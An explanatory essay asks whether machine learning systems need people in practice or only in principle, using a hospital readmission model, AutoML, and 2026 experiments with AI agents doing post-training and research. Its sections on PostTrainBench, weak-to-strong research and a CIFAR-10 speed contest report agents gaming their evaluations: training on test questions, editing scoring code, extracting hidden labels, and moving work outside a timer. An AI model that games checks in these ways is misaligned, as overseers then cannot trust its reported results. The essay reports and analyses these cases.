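# Do machine learning systems need people, in practice or only in principle?

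## What does it mean to say that a learning system needs people?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. A conventional program follows rules that a person wrote. In the most common kind of machine learning, a person instead supplies many past cases with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in a mathematical function, called the model, until its outputs come close to those answers. The model can then produce answers for new cases.

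People take part in machine learning at many points, from picking the problem to acting on the output. Saying that a learning system "needs" them can mean that it gives worse results without them. It can also mean that people ought to take part, for reasons such as responsibility, even if the results would be just as good without them. Evidence about accuracy is relevant only to the first claim.

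### From a hospital's problem to a nurse's decision

Many hospital patients are readmitted within weeks of going home. If staff knew who was likely to return, they could offer those patients follow-up calls or home care. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, built a model for this purpose at a branch of National Taiwan University Hospital. Clinicians have not yet used it, but how it was built shows most of the pipeline, the steps from choosing a problem to acting on a model's output.

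The first step is to choose the target, the thing the model will predict. If the target is readmission, people have to decide which returns to hospital count. The US health department, HHS, uses a quality measure that counts unplanned readmissions, for any cause, to an acute care hospital within 30 days of discharge, so someone has to define "unplanned". Under the rules in a National Quality Forum document, a few types of care, such as transplant surgery, are always planned. Any other readmission is planned only if it is non-acute and for a scheduled procedure. Po and colleagues' records did not reliably mark planned returns, so they counted any return to the same hospital within 30 days. By that definition, a patient who dies at home in the second week without coming back counts as a non-readmission, just like one who recovers. The team checked separately what happened when they treated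 deaths differently. *Assessing the impact of social determinants of health on predictive models* includes death in the target itself, on the ground that an early death after discharge is also a sign of poor care.

A data scientist turns a practical aim into a quantity in the data, and domain experts, who know the field the data come from, judge whether that quantity makes sense. They may go back and forth for a long time. One data scientist interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) worked with a vet on rules for recognising animal diseases in clinical records, and went through 20 to 30 rounds of correction before the rules were good enough.

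Next, someone has to collect the cases and attach the right answer, or label, to each. Po and colleagues took 41,935 discharges from 2017 and 2018 and got their labels from two existing fields, one for returns on days 1 to 14 and one for days 15 to 30. An earlier version of the analysis had mistakenly used only the second field and put the readmission rate at 9.7%. An audit found the error, and the true rate was about 21%. When the records don't contain the answer, annotators supply it. Havranek, Bosancic and colleagues (2026), in *A probabilistic approach to enhance the efficiency of case finding*, wanted to know which readmissions a Swiss hospital group could have prevented. Four reviewers (doctors and a final-year medical student) read the files of 300 readmissions and judged whether each was unplanned, potentially preventable or most likely preventable. Two reviewers read 30 of the cases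 independently, to check how much the judgment depended on the reviewer. Each of these labels would train a model to predict something different.

Training is automatic once the data scientist has chosen the inputs and the type of model. Po and colleagues used age band, sex, length of stay, diagnosis group and where the patient went after discharge, and tried three standard methods. AutoML, software that searches for a good model and its settings, can make many of these choices too. The team trained on patients from 2017, then ran a held-out test, scoring the result on patients from 2018 who had been kept out of the training. The US standards agency NIST recommends keeping the people who verify a model separate from those who build and use it.

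At deployment, programmers connect the model to the hospital's record system so that the score arrives in time for the ward team to act on it. This is difficult because, as *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record* points out, some of the best predictors, such as length of stay, only become available at discharge or later. Po and colleagues propose starting with a silent run, in which the system computes scores but hides them from clinicians while staff look for gaps in the data and estimate the extra work. After launch, an operator monitors the system for faults and for distribution shift, a change in the world that makes new patients differ from those in the training data. Even a new way of coding diagnoses could make the scores less reliable. NIST's *Appendix A*, which lists the roles people have around an AI system, also includes domain experts and auditors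 in this work.

Last, someone acts on the output. In the hospital, this is a nurse or case manager who can take only a limited number of patients. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* models the obvious policy of taking the highest-risk patients until the day's places run out. But the patients most likely to return may not be the ones whom help would keep at home. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (2020) points out that even a perfect forecast of who will return would not settle whom to treat. Po and colleagues therefore want a high score to prompt a nurse's assessment rather than automatically enrol the patient in a service.

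### A test for practical necessity

We can test whether the system needs a person at any of these steps by replacing the person with the best automated substitute available and checking whether a stated measure falls. If it does, the person is a practical necessity at that step. The readmission model provides one possible trial for each role.

| Person removed | Automated substitute | A measure that might fall |
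|---|---|---|
| Programmer | An agent, an AI model that writes and runs the connecting code by itself | Share of scores that reach the ward correctly and on time |
| Data scientist | AutoML | Accuracy on the held-out year |
| Annotator | A language model reading the same patient files | Agreement with a panel of senior doctors |
| Domain expert | A language model drafting the rules for "unplanned" | Share of records the rules put in the wrong class |
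| Operator | Automatic alarms for missing data and drifting scores | Speed at which faults come to light |
| Final decision-maker | A rule that enrols the highest-scoring patients | Readmissions prevented per hour of nursing |

The result of removing people from a learning system depends on what replaces them. If a hospital removes its annotators and doesn't replace them, it has no labels and this kind of training stops. This shows that the method needs labels, but not whether they have to come from people. The choice of measure can also bias the result. If a substitute is scored by its agreement with senior doctors, it can at best match them, however good it is at spotting preventable readmissions.

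Writers often call people essential without testing whether they are. Yuen (2026), in *Advancing Cognitive Pairwise Comparisons for Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence and Data Science*, observes that commercial AutoML products frequently give different results on the same problem because their designers started from different assumptions, and concludes that human involvement "remains essential" in decision-making. The observation may well be right, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. If the products disagree, some are probably worse than others at that problem. Only a test would show whether a person who picks among them or corrects them would do better than the best product alone.

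The test's answer holds only for one task, one measure and one date. A hospital might find that it can do without annotators for marking planned returns, where a few rules cover most cases, but still needs them for judging preventability. Or suppose nurses sometimes pass over the patient with the highest score in favour of one they think they can help. Their choices match later readmissions less well than the scores do but may prevent more readmissions, so whether the nurses improve the results depends on which of the two is measured. The best available substitute also changes whenever someone releases a better model, so a trial from three years ago is evidence only about the software of that time. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, describes a moving boundary between tasks where people and machines do better together and tasks where the stronger of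 the two does at least as well alone.

### What remains when the measure does not fall

Suppose the hospital runs the last trial in the table, and the automatic rule prevents as many readmissions as the nurses did. A patient who is refused home care might still want a person to explain the refusal and, if necessary, reverse it. This demand is a principled requirement, meaning one that calls for human involvement on moral, legal or political grounds even when the results are equally good without it.

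*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) defends such a requirement by separating safety from legitimacy. A system is safe if it avoids certain harms, while a decision is legitimate if it comes from a proper procedure and is accountable to the people it affects. A benefits office could classify every claimant correctly and still give them no real way to challenge the rule it applies, so better accuracy would not remove the case for human review. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) bases the requirement instead on the claim that people, unlike machines, can bear moral responsibility.

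The same person can serve both kinds of purpose. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list several roles for the human. Some, such as correcting errors and bias or keeping the system resilient, depend on results, while the justificatory, dignitary and accountability roles mostly do not. One nurse may fill all of these roles at once, so it is easy to defend the nurse's place on grounds of accuracy and then switch to dignity when the accuracy figures disappoint. A fair way to find out which claim someone holds is to ask whether they would drop it if the machine did equally well alone. Someone who would drop it is making a practical claim, while someone who would keep it should also say how much worse the results could get before they gave up the principle, because a person can make results worse as well as better.

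### Choosing the goal

Neither definition quite fits the choice of the goal. Running the removal test on whoever chose the hospital's target would mean comparing that target with one that software picked, and any measure used to compare them already assumes a goal. For example, a target that includes deaths will probably look better if the hospital wants fewer avoidable deaths, but the official definition will probably look better if it wants to do well in official statistics.

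Data scientists regularly meet a small version of this problem. Guerdan and colleagues note that no database has a column for a patient's "healthcare need", so a data scientist may predict the cost of care instead. Their interviewees weighed whether a target captured what they cared about against other considerations, such as its simplicity and how well a model could predict it. One set out to predict health complications of diabetes, found heart problems hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. The switch improved predictive accuracy, but the model was now predicting something else. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Passi and Barocas describe a company's data science team trying to predict the quality of sales leads, which they call "not a preexisting variable waiting to be measured". The team's definition of quality partly created what the team then tried to predict.

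We can still apply the removal test to much of this work once someone has set a higher aim. If the aim is fewer avoidable deaths, a hospital can test whether software proposes better targets than its data scientists do. But someone chose that aim, and appealing to a still higher one only raises the question of who chose that. Eventually the answer depends on what the hospital, its patients or a government wants. People may choose these ends badly, but until someone has chosen, there is no score on which a machine could beat them.

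### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

People who play a part in a running system are usually described as being "in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person has to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action; and to machine learning, where the person's responses become training data.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define human involvement by its causal role. A human is in the loop if no output takes effect without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the system runs by default and the person can stop or change what it does. In the hospital, a nurse who must approve every enrolment in home care is in the loop. If the system enrols patients overnight and a case manager can cancel before the service starts, the case manager is on the loop. Under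 full automation, the enrolments go through and nobody can intervene, though people may well have chosen the target and labelled the data beforehand. A person whose signature is required is in the loop, however routine signing has become.

A human approval step is necessary only in the sense that the process stops without it, and a hospital can create that kind of need by adding an "approve" button. A nurse who clicks the button on every case without reading it is in the loop, but removing both the nurse and the button would not change any outcome.

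Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, distinguish systems differently, by who controls the decision. Their first example is a system that recommends videos. A person may correct it, but the software treats the correction as another input and selects what to show. This is a human in the machine's loop. In their second example, a physician prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury, and software suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician may change the prescription, or may keep it because the pain is acute. Here the AI is in the human's loop, and the treatment would go ahead without the software. Natarajan and colleagues argue that researchers call many systems of the second kind "human in the loop", which is nearly the opposite of the truth. This usage conflicts with Baum and Laux's definition, under which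 the physician is in the loop and the person correcting video recommendations is not.

The distinction affects what to measure. Accuracy is a reasonable score for the video recommender, but for the physician's software, Natarajan and colleagues want to measure what happens to the patients. They regard ablation, which means removing one component to see what changes, as indispensable. They also ask whether a task that a person already performs needs the AI at all, which applies the removal test to the AI instead of the person.

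### Person alone, machine alone, both together

To run the test in both directions, a study of decisions needs three figures on the same measure: how well the person does alone (H), how well the machine does alone (A), and how well the person does with the machine (HA). In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" for cases where the pair beats the person alone (HA > H). They use "synergy", which others call complementarity, for cases where the pair beats both the person alone and the machine alone (HA > max(H, A)). *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) states the same conditions in terms of the probability that the final decision is correct.

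Augmentation can occur without complementarity. In an invented example, nurses alone, the model alone, and nurses who can see the model's score each name the same number of patients as likely to return. Of every 100 patients who do return, the nurses alone had named 60, the model alone 75, and the nurses with the score 70. The score helped the nurses, which is augmentation, but they still did worse than the model alone, so there is no complementarity. On this measure, the hospital would do better to use the model by itself. If the nurses with the score had named 80, the hospital would need both the nurses and the model.

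A person is a practical necessity at the decision step when either the person alone (H) or the person with the machine (HA) does better than the machine alone (A), or max(H, HA) > A. A study that never measures A cannot show this, however much the machine helped the people in it. Some outcomes have no machine-alone result to measure, such as a student learning chess, and *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* notes that a study of such an outcome can establish only augmentation.

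## Can a model be built without data scientists and programmers?

Once a hospital has chosen what its model should predict and how to score the predictions, what remains is for data scientists to choose a type of model and a way of training it, and for programmers to write the code. Software has done part of this work for more than a decade. In several experiments in 2026, AI agents did nearly all of it, and in one experiment the resulting model scored about as well as a version its maker had released.

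### Automatic search

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone has to fix before training starts. For example, a decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, and the maximum number of questions in a series is a hyperparameter. The tree misses real patterns if this limit is too low and memorises individual patients if it is too high. Data scientists used to try a few algorithms and adjust the settings of each by hand. Auto-WEKA, an AutoML program that researchers at the University of British Columbia released in 2013, searched over algorithms and settings together.

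This kind of search minimises the average validation loss. The loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse, and validation means measuring it on cases left out of training. The software cuts the data into k parts. For each part i, it trains algorithm A with settings λ on all the other parts and measures the loss on part i, written Lᵢ(A, λ). The problem is then to

minimise [L₁(A, λ) + L₂(A, λ) + … + Lₖ(A, λ)] / k

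over every algorithm A and all the settings λ that A allows. Each combination costs k training runs, so nobody can afford to try them all.

Bayesian optimisation is a common way to choose what to try next. Suppose the software has tried 20 combinations and the best average loss is 0.30. It starts a new round by fitting a second model, which needs much less computation, to those 20 results. This second model predicts the loss for any untried combination and gives a standard deviation to show how uncertain the prediction is. One candidate closely resembles combinations that did well, and has a predicted loss of 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Another is unlike anything tried so far, and has a predicted loss of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

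The software then works out each candidate's expected improvement, the average amount by which it would beat 0.30, counting any failure to beat it as zero. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, this is about 0.0008 for the first candidate and 0.0084 for the second. The software therefore tries the second next. Its predicted loss is worse, but it has a better chance of beating 0.30 by a wide margin. The software trains it k times, adds the measured loss to the list as result 21, and refits the model that predicts loss. It repeats this until the time or money runs out.

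Classical AutoML left people to choose the target, gather the data and construct most of the features, the inputs computed from raw records, such as a patient's number of admissions in the past year. Some programs could rescale or drop columns, but only in a table that someone gave them. An AutoML search would not have caught the labelling error in the Taiwanese readmission study. It would have found a good model for the wrong labels, and the validation loss would not have revealed the problem because the validation cases had the same error.

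### Ten hours on one chip

An agent can go further than a search program because it can open the data, search the web for more and write new training code. Researchers have mostly tested this on post-training, which turns a base model, a language model that only continues text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems. Teams at AI companies normally do this work, and standard sets of questions, called benchmarks, measure the results.

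*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) paired four small base models with seven benchmarks covering maths, code, science, health advice, creative writing and the use of software functions. For each pair, an agent had 10 hours on one H100, a chip used to train large models. It had internet access but no starter code, training data or recommended settings, and no human help during the run.

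In *PostTrainBench*, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the base models' weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the makers' own instruction-tuned versions of the same models scored 51.1%. The paper's later conference version reports 27.9% for the best agent, still far below the makers' versions. The gain over the base models is also less impressive than it looks, because base models often lose marks for answering in the wrong format. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raises their score to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent could reach around 30% just by teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers.

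The agents sometimes beat the companies' own versions on single benchmarks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google had trained a general assistant, while the agent could train for that one benchmark alone.

Some agents also cheated, most simply by training on the test questions. A second AI model checked the runs, and any run it flagged received only the base model's score. It flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for contaminated data 12 times in 84 runs. In one case, the agent had copied test problems and renamed the functions in them. Rank and colleagues had added the check after an agent in an earlier version edited the scoring code to inflate its result.

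These agents lacked ordinary know-how, among other things. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote down the working habits of experienced engineers as tools and rules for agents, such as inspecting the benchmark's real format before building data, doing a small run before a large one, and logging each attempt. On PostTrainBench's tasks, the package raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2 to 26.9 and the score of a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 12.1 to 19.6. Human experience improved the results here, though no engineer had to be present.

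### Four days on 32 chips

By October the best result came from *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which four Claude Opus 5.5 agents post-trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The work cost about $12,000, roughly nine-tenths for chips and the rest for running the agents.

| | PostTrainBench | Athanor |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | One per run, the best being Claude Opus 4.6 | Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents sharing their work |
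| Time | 10 hours | 104 hours |
| Chips | 1 | 32 |
| Help provided | Internet access and an evaluation script | Starter code, cleaned public data, and services that run and score experiments |
| Task | One benchmark per model | Six abilities in one model |
| Base model's score | 7.5% | 15.9 on the development suite, 9.2 on the held-out suite |
| Score after the agents' training | 23.2% | 67.3 and 48.2 |
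| Maker's own version | 51.1% | 66.5 and 47.9 |

The agents could score their models on the development suite at any time. The held-out suite tested the same six abilities with different questions, and the agents did not know it existed. A long search can produce models that fit the peculiarities of the test used to score them, but most of the gain on the development suite carried over to the held-out suite.

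The agents' model matched the official July 2025 release, but its lead is too small to count as a win. That lead comes from a measurement added after the campaign, which allowed longer answers. Under the original limits, the agents' model was slightly behind, with 66.1 against 66.4 on the development suite and 46.7 against 48.0 on the held-out one. The two models also differed widely on individual abilities. In the later measurement, the agents' model scored 95.6 on multi-step action in simulated households, against 81.8 for the official model, but only 63.0 on logic puzzles, against 79.5. Alibaba's human team also has a model of the same size that is well ahead of the agents' model. It reasons at length before answering and scored 80.5 on the development suite and 63.0 on the held-out one.

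The agents worked much as a data scientist would. First, each trained the base model on worked solutions from public datasets. One agent then examined its model's unfinished answers and found that many were stuck repeating the same text. The evaluator mostly had the model pick the most likely next word at each step, which made these loops common. During reinforcement learning, where the model tries problems and a program rewards correct answers, the model picked words partly at random and rarely looped, so training did little to reduce loops under the evaluator's method. The agent changed the training code so that a quarter of the practice answers used that method. Loops in its small validation set fell from 86 to 18, and with a rebuilt set of training problems its development score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. The other three agents copied the change within hours.

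The agents then averaged the numbers inside one another's models, which often produced a model better than any of the originals. Next, they had the merged models solve each problem several times, kept the shortest correct solution to each, and trained models on those. These methods were already known, but the agents worked out how to combine them and fixed what went wrong.

### Why the two results differ

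PostTrainBench's agents had too little computing power to follow this recipe. Athanor's final model was derived from three models that agents had trained on the public datasets at the start. Each of those three training runs took between 51 and 68 chip-hours, at least five times what PostTrainBench allowed for an entire run. Athanor's full campaign used about 3,100 chip-hours.

More time alone would probably not have closed the gap. When Rank and colleagues tried 20-hour runs, their agents often stopped before the tenth hour. Athanor's agents were newer, and its software resumed them whenever a result came in, so they could start a job, wait without using tokens (the chunks of text that users are billed for), and then continue.

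The starter code also helped. Run unchanged, without any research by the agents, it raised the base model's score from 16.1 to 36.4 under the original measurement. The agents' choices then raised the score to 66.1. Nobody has varied the agent, the hardware and the tools one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed. A run of Claude Opus 5.5 under PostTrainBench's 10-hour limit would at least separate the newer agent's effect from the rest.

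### What people still supplied

Zhou and colleagues gave their agents no research advice, but they provided much else. They set the goal in a single sentence asking for the highest possible development score. They chose the six abilities and built the evaluator, which the agents could not alter. They wrote the starter code and tools, which they had improved after reading the records of earlier campaigns to find where agents lost time. They also assembled 447 public datasets and used software to remove overlaps with the test questions.

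Much of that data came from stronger models. The agents were not allowed to call another model as a teacher, but their main source of training data, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, is a collection of reasoning that its publishers had obtained from a stronger model. The experiment therefore shows what agents can do with public data produced by other people and models, but not that they could start from the base model alone.

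During the campaign an operator replaced chips that the computing platform took back, and sent a few messages, one of which had a large effect. At hour 15.8 the operator told the agents that the final result would count the team's best model, a rule missing from their instructions. Until then no agent had used a teammate's model. The first agent to do so fetched one 56 seconds after the message, and from hour 21 every new best model combined the training of several agents. A person supplied the missing rule, but complete instructions at the start would have had the same effect.

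Zhou and colleagues suggest that agents could also build the benchmarks, tools and data. They did not try this, so whether these preparations need people in practice remains untested.

The campaign's records do show a weakness in how the agents handled data: they checked its form well but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. In the first six hours each agent read some 30 to 70 excerpts, and the agents rejected collections whose solutions were too long, removed 1,093 items that the reward program could not score, and repaired a filter that had marked every puzzle as a duplicate. But one agent noted that some reference answers looked "like noise", planned a filter to remove them, and never ran it. Some conversion code also marked solutions as verified without comparing them with the expected answer.

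The agents also explored few alternatives. Within an hour, all four had picked AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled as their largest data source, and none compared it with another source under equal conditions. At hour 36, one agent started over with different data, but dropped that model because its score stayed near 55 while the team's best was near 62. A good data scientist might have checked more answers and tried more sources. No human team worked with the same budget and tools, so it is unknown whether this would have raised the final score.

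### Agents against researchers

Anthropic did compare agents with people on the same problem, although the two sides put in unequal effort. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work on training a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

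PGR = (trained strong model − weak model) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with true labels. A training method that gets the strong model to 75% would have a PGR of 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. The agents, trying to raise the same score, reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But the agents ran for a combined 800 hours, while two people working round the clock for a week could manage only 336. The agents were also free to invent new methods. Given months, a research group might have come much closer to 0.97.

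In Wen and colleagues' main experiment, each agent began with a different, deliberately vague direction from the researchers, such as using tools that look inside the model. When the team removed these directions, the agents settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress. They still reached almost three times the score of the two human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the work. The team also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which worked much worse. That changed both who wrote the advice and how specific it was, so it doesn't settle whether Claude could write good vague directions.

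Agents did worse when more detailed human guidance made them follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding and testing, because they could no longer run a small check before committing to a large experiment. Zhou and colleagues had a similar experience with earlier versions of Athanor. This seems to conflict with the gains that Yu and colleagues got from written workflows. Their package also contained working training tools, which may explain the difference. Athanor supplies such tools too, but without telling agents what to do with them. Stronger agents may also need less guidance.

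The winning method partly worked on other tasks. Its PGR was 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the human figure for code. The second-best method worked on maths but made performance on code worse. The near-perfect score on a small model has not yet led to a better large model. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They tested only one simple version, so the method may still work.

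Some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the maths task, one ignored the weak model and always chose the most common answer, which was usually right. On the code task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others extracted hidden labels from the scoring service by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries, and Anthropic concludes that "human oversight remains essential". The experiment shows that an unguarded automatic score was not enough. People caught the cheating, but nobody tested whether another AI could have caught it, as the judge in PostTrainBench often did.

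Anthropic later had Claude agents train models to do better on public benchmarks of several alignment failures, including deception and flattery. On deception, the agents' best method closed more of the gap to a perfect score than experienced researchers' ideas did.

### When people have to regrade the result

A contest in fast training shows how much an automatic score can mislead. Entrants train an image-recognition model to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures, as quickly as they can on one chip. The record was 1.98 seconds. Evaluators gave the record program to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, with five runs each and up to 100 million tokens per run. Only Claude Fable 5 improved it.

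Fable's useful idea was to start training on pictures shrunk to 24 pixels on a side and move up to the full 32, so the early steps took less computation. Researchers had long done this with larger pictures, but no public entry in this contest had. Opus 4.8 also produced the idea but discarded it after wrongly concluding that an existing program already used it.

Fable also reduced its measured time without making training faster. It moved data preparation to before the clock started, resubmitted near-identical programs to try to get a faster machine, and paused for an untimed minute to let the chip cool. By the automatic timer, Fable's runs ended up 22% faster than the record. After the evaluators audited the changes, removed the tricks and reran the best program 200 times, the improvement was 7.6%, for a time of 1.828 seconds.

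Fable had still set a record that the other two models could not, without needing people to find the improvement. But measuring the improvement did require people, at least when the alternative was a simple timer, because someone had to decide which savings went against the purpose of the contest. Once people had decided, they could change the timer to apply the new rule automatically, for example by counting every entrant's preparation time. Another model might have made the same judgment, but the evaluators did not compare their audit with an automated one.

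### How far agents have replaced research staff at OpenAI

Inside an AI company the goal is seldom a single number, and people and agents work side by side. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

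eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure comes from adding together the agents' running time, which totals 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day. Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as "more than three days of research output" for each human day, but running time can overstate output. If ten agents each spend an hour on the same bad idea, the total rises by ten hours without any progress in the research. Running time can also understate output, since an agent may write in ten minutes what would take a programmer all day.

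Agent runtime also depends on whether waiting is counted. Athanor's four agents were in session for a combined total of about 416 hours, but they spent 87% of that time waiting for experiments to finish. They spent about 9%, or 37 hours, thinking or running commands. The same campaign therefore took either 52 eight-hour agent-workdays or fewer than five, depending on what is counted. Runtime measures how heavily a company uses agents, but measuring what they contribute would require comparing the research finished with and without them.

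Some of OpenAI's other evidence comes closer to measuring replacement. Several teams have held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel have also fallen, and OpenAI has seen no sign that the questions moved to another channel run by people. Researchers now often seem to prefer the agent to a colleague for this kind of troubleshooting.

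Longer tasks still involve people. An AI classifier sorted researchers' requests by how long a person would have needed and by whether the agent succeeded. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI takes this to mean that agents need significant human steering. That is plausible, but the figure measures only how often people intervened. Without help, some of those tasks might still have succeeded, perhaps more slowly, and others might have failed. OpenAI could test this by withholding help from a random half of such tasks and measuring how far the success rate falls.

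## What do human judgement and domain knowledge add to building a model?

Agents can improve a model's score on a metric that someone gives them. But a model can score well and still be wrong for its purpose, as the Taiwanese readmission model would have been if nobody had audited its labels. Athanor's agents rarely checked whether their training answers were correct, and their scores still rose. Catching such faults takes knowledge of the field, or a sense of when a result is too odd or too weak to accept. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether agents have this knowledge or judgement, and in most of them the agents fell short. It is less clear from these experiments whether a person has to supply what the agents lack.

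### Faults that a held-out test cannot find

In the 1990s, American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home (Caruana et al., 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.) Nobody could read what the network had learned. But another model trained on the same data produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

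The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that knows about the asthma but not the treatment learns an average over the two kinds of care:

P(death | asthma) = P(intensive care | asthma) × P(death | asthma, intensive care) + P(ordinary care | asthma) × P(death | asthma, ordinary care)

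Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of asthma patients go to intensive care, where 4% die, and that 25% of the remaining asthma patients die. Their average death rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 25%, or about 6%. If 11% of patients without asthma die, the model will rank asthma patients as safer. In a held-out test it will be right, because the test patients went through the same hospitals and got the same intensive care. But the hospital wants to know what happens to patients it sends home, and for those with asthma the risk is nearer 25%. If a doctor corrected the model to predict 25%, its test score would get worse. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients, since it might have learned other patterns of this kind that no one had spotted.

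In a second well-known case, the model had the wrong target. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied commercial software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted what each patient would cost. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

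A held-out test of this software compares predicted cost with actual cost. The training and test records both contain the lower spending on Black patients, so reproducing it doesn't lower a model's score. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault only by using another measure, the number of chronic conditions. They also trained new models on the same records. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Comparing the models' accuracy can't settle which one to use, because they predict different things.

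People who knew some medicine found both faults. But people had also chosen cost as the target, and health systems full of doctors had used the software without noticing the problem, so having domain experts does not guarantee that faults will be caught. Today, the checking may not have to be done by people. The danger of asthma in pneumonia is textbook knowledge, and a current language model would probably identify the rule as wrong if someone showed it the rule. A program can check whether patients with equal scores are equally ill, once someone has decided that illness is what matters. It is uncertain whether an agent would look for such a fault if finding it would not improve its score.

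### A contest that rewarded domain knowledge

Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDS Technical Report*, tried to measure what data scientists add when a task depends on knowing an industry. They wrote 17 prediction challenges in healthcare, insurance, banking, manufacturing, commerce and food production. Each had a main table plus extra material such as photographs, clinical notes or PDFs. In October 2025, 80 people in 29 teams competed for ten days, using any AI tools they liked. Luo and colleagues later ran AI agents alone on the same challenges and worked out where each would have placed. The best agent, MorphMind, would have come 9th, followed by Claude Code in 10th and Julius AI in 11th. Two of the paper's co-authors are affiliated with the company that makes MorphMind.

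Some teams reported that in the healthcare challenges they compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges and built inputs from the differences. Others reported adding lending rules, such as thresholds for credit risk. Some picked a model with a slightly lower validation score because they suspected that the top one had fitted quirks of the data. Several started with fully automatic agents but went back to directing the AI themselves. Luo and colleagues conclude that data science still needs human expertise, and that people working with AI do better than either alone.

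The contest supports much less than that. Luo and colleagues generated the data artificially and used the extra material to hide some of the information that determines the answer. They then checked that a standard method using only the main table did badly, so the weakness of generic methods was built into the contest before it produced any results. The contest could still test whether agents would find the hidden information, and mostly the agents didn't. They trained standard models and made little use of the pictures.

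Time may explain much of this. An agent had ten minutes for each challenge, or less than three hours for all 17. The teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per challenge, each of which returned a score. Ten minutes is little time to try several ways of extracting information from a folder of photographs, regardless of the agent's knowledge of roofs or car damage.

Other features of the comparison favoured the agents. They ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, while the teams had the AI tools of October 2025. The scoring helped them too. On each challenge, a team's score was

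q = (n + 1 − r) / n

where n is the number of teams that submitted and r is the team's rank among them. With 20 teams, fifth place earns 0.80. A skipped challenge earned zero, and half the teams ended with an overall score of 0.156 or less, which suggests that many skipped most of the challenges. MorphMind entered everything, so 9th place flatters it. Its overall score of 0.510 means that it typically finished near the middle of the teams that had bothered to submit. The winning team scored 0.860. On predicting hospital readmissions, where one might expect medical knowledge to matter, MorphMind beat about three-quarters of the submissions.

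AgentDS measured people with AI (HA) and AI alone under a tight limit (A), but not people alone (H), since every team could use AI. It therefore did not test the claim that collaboration beats people alone. The best teams beat the agents, but their advantage could have come from knowledge, time or the 100 submissions. Giving the same agents ten days would help to separate these explanations and show whether the agents lacked domain knowledge at all. Normal ranges for vital signs are in any nursing textbook, so the people who used them may have contributed the idea of looking them up more than the facts themselves.

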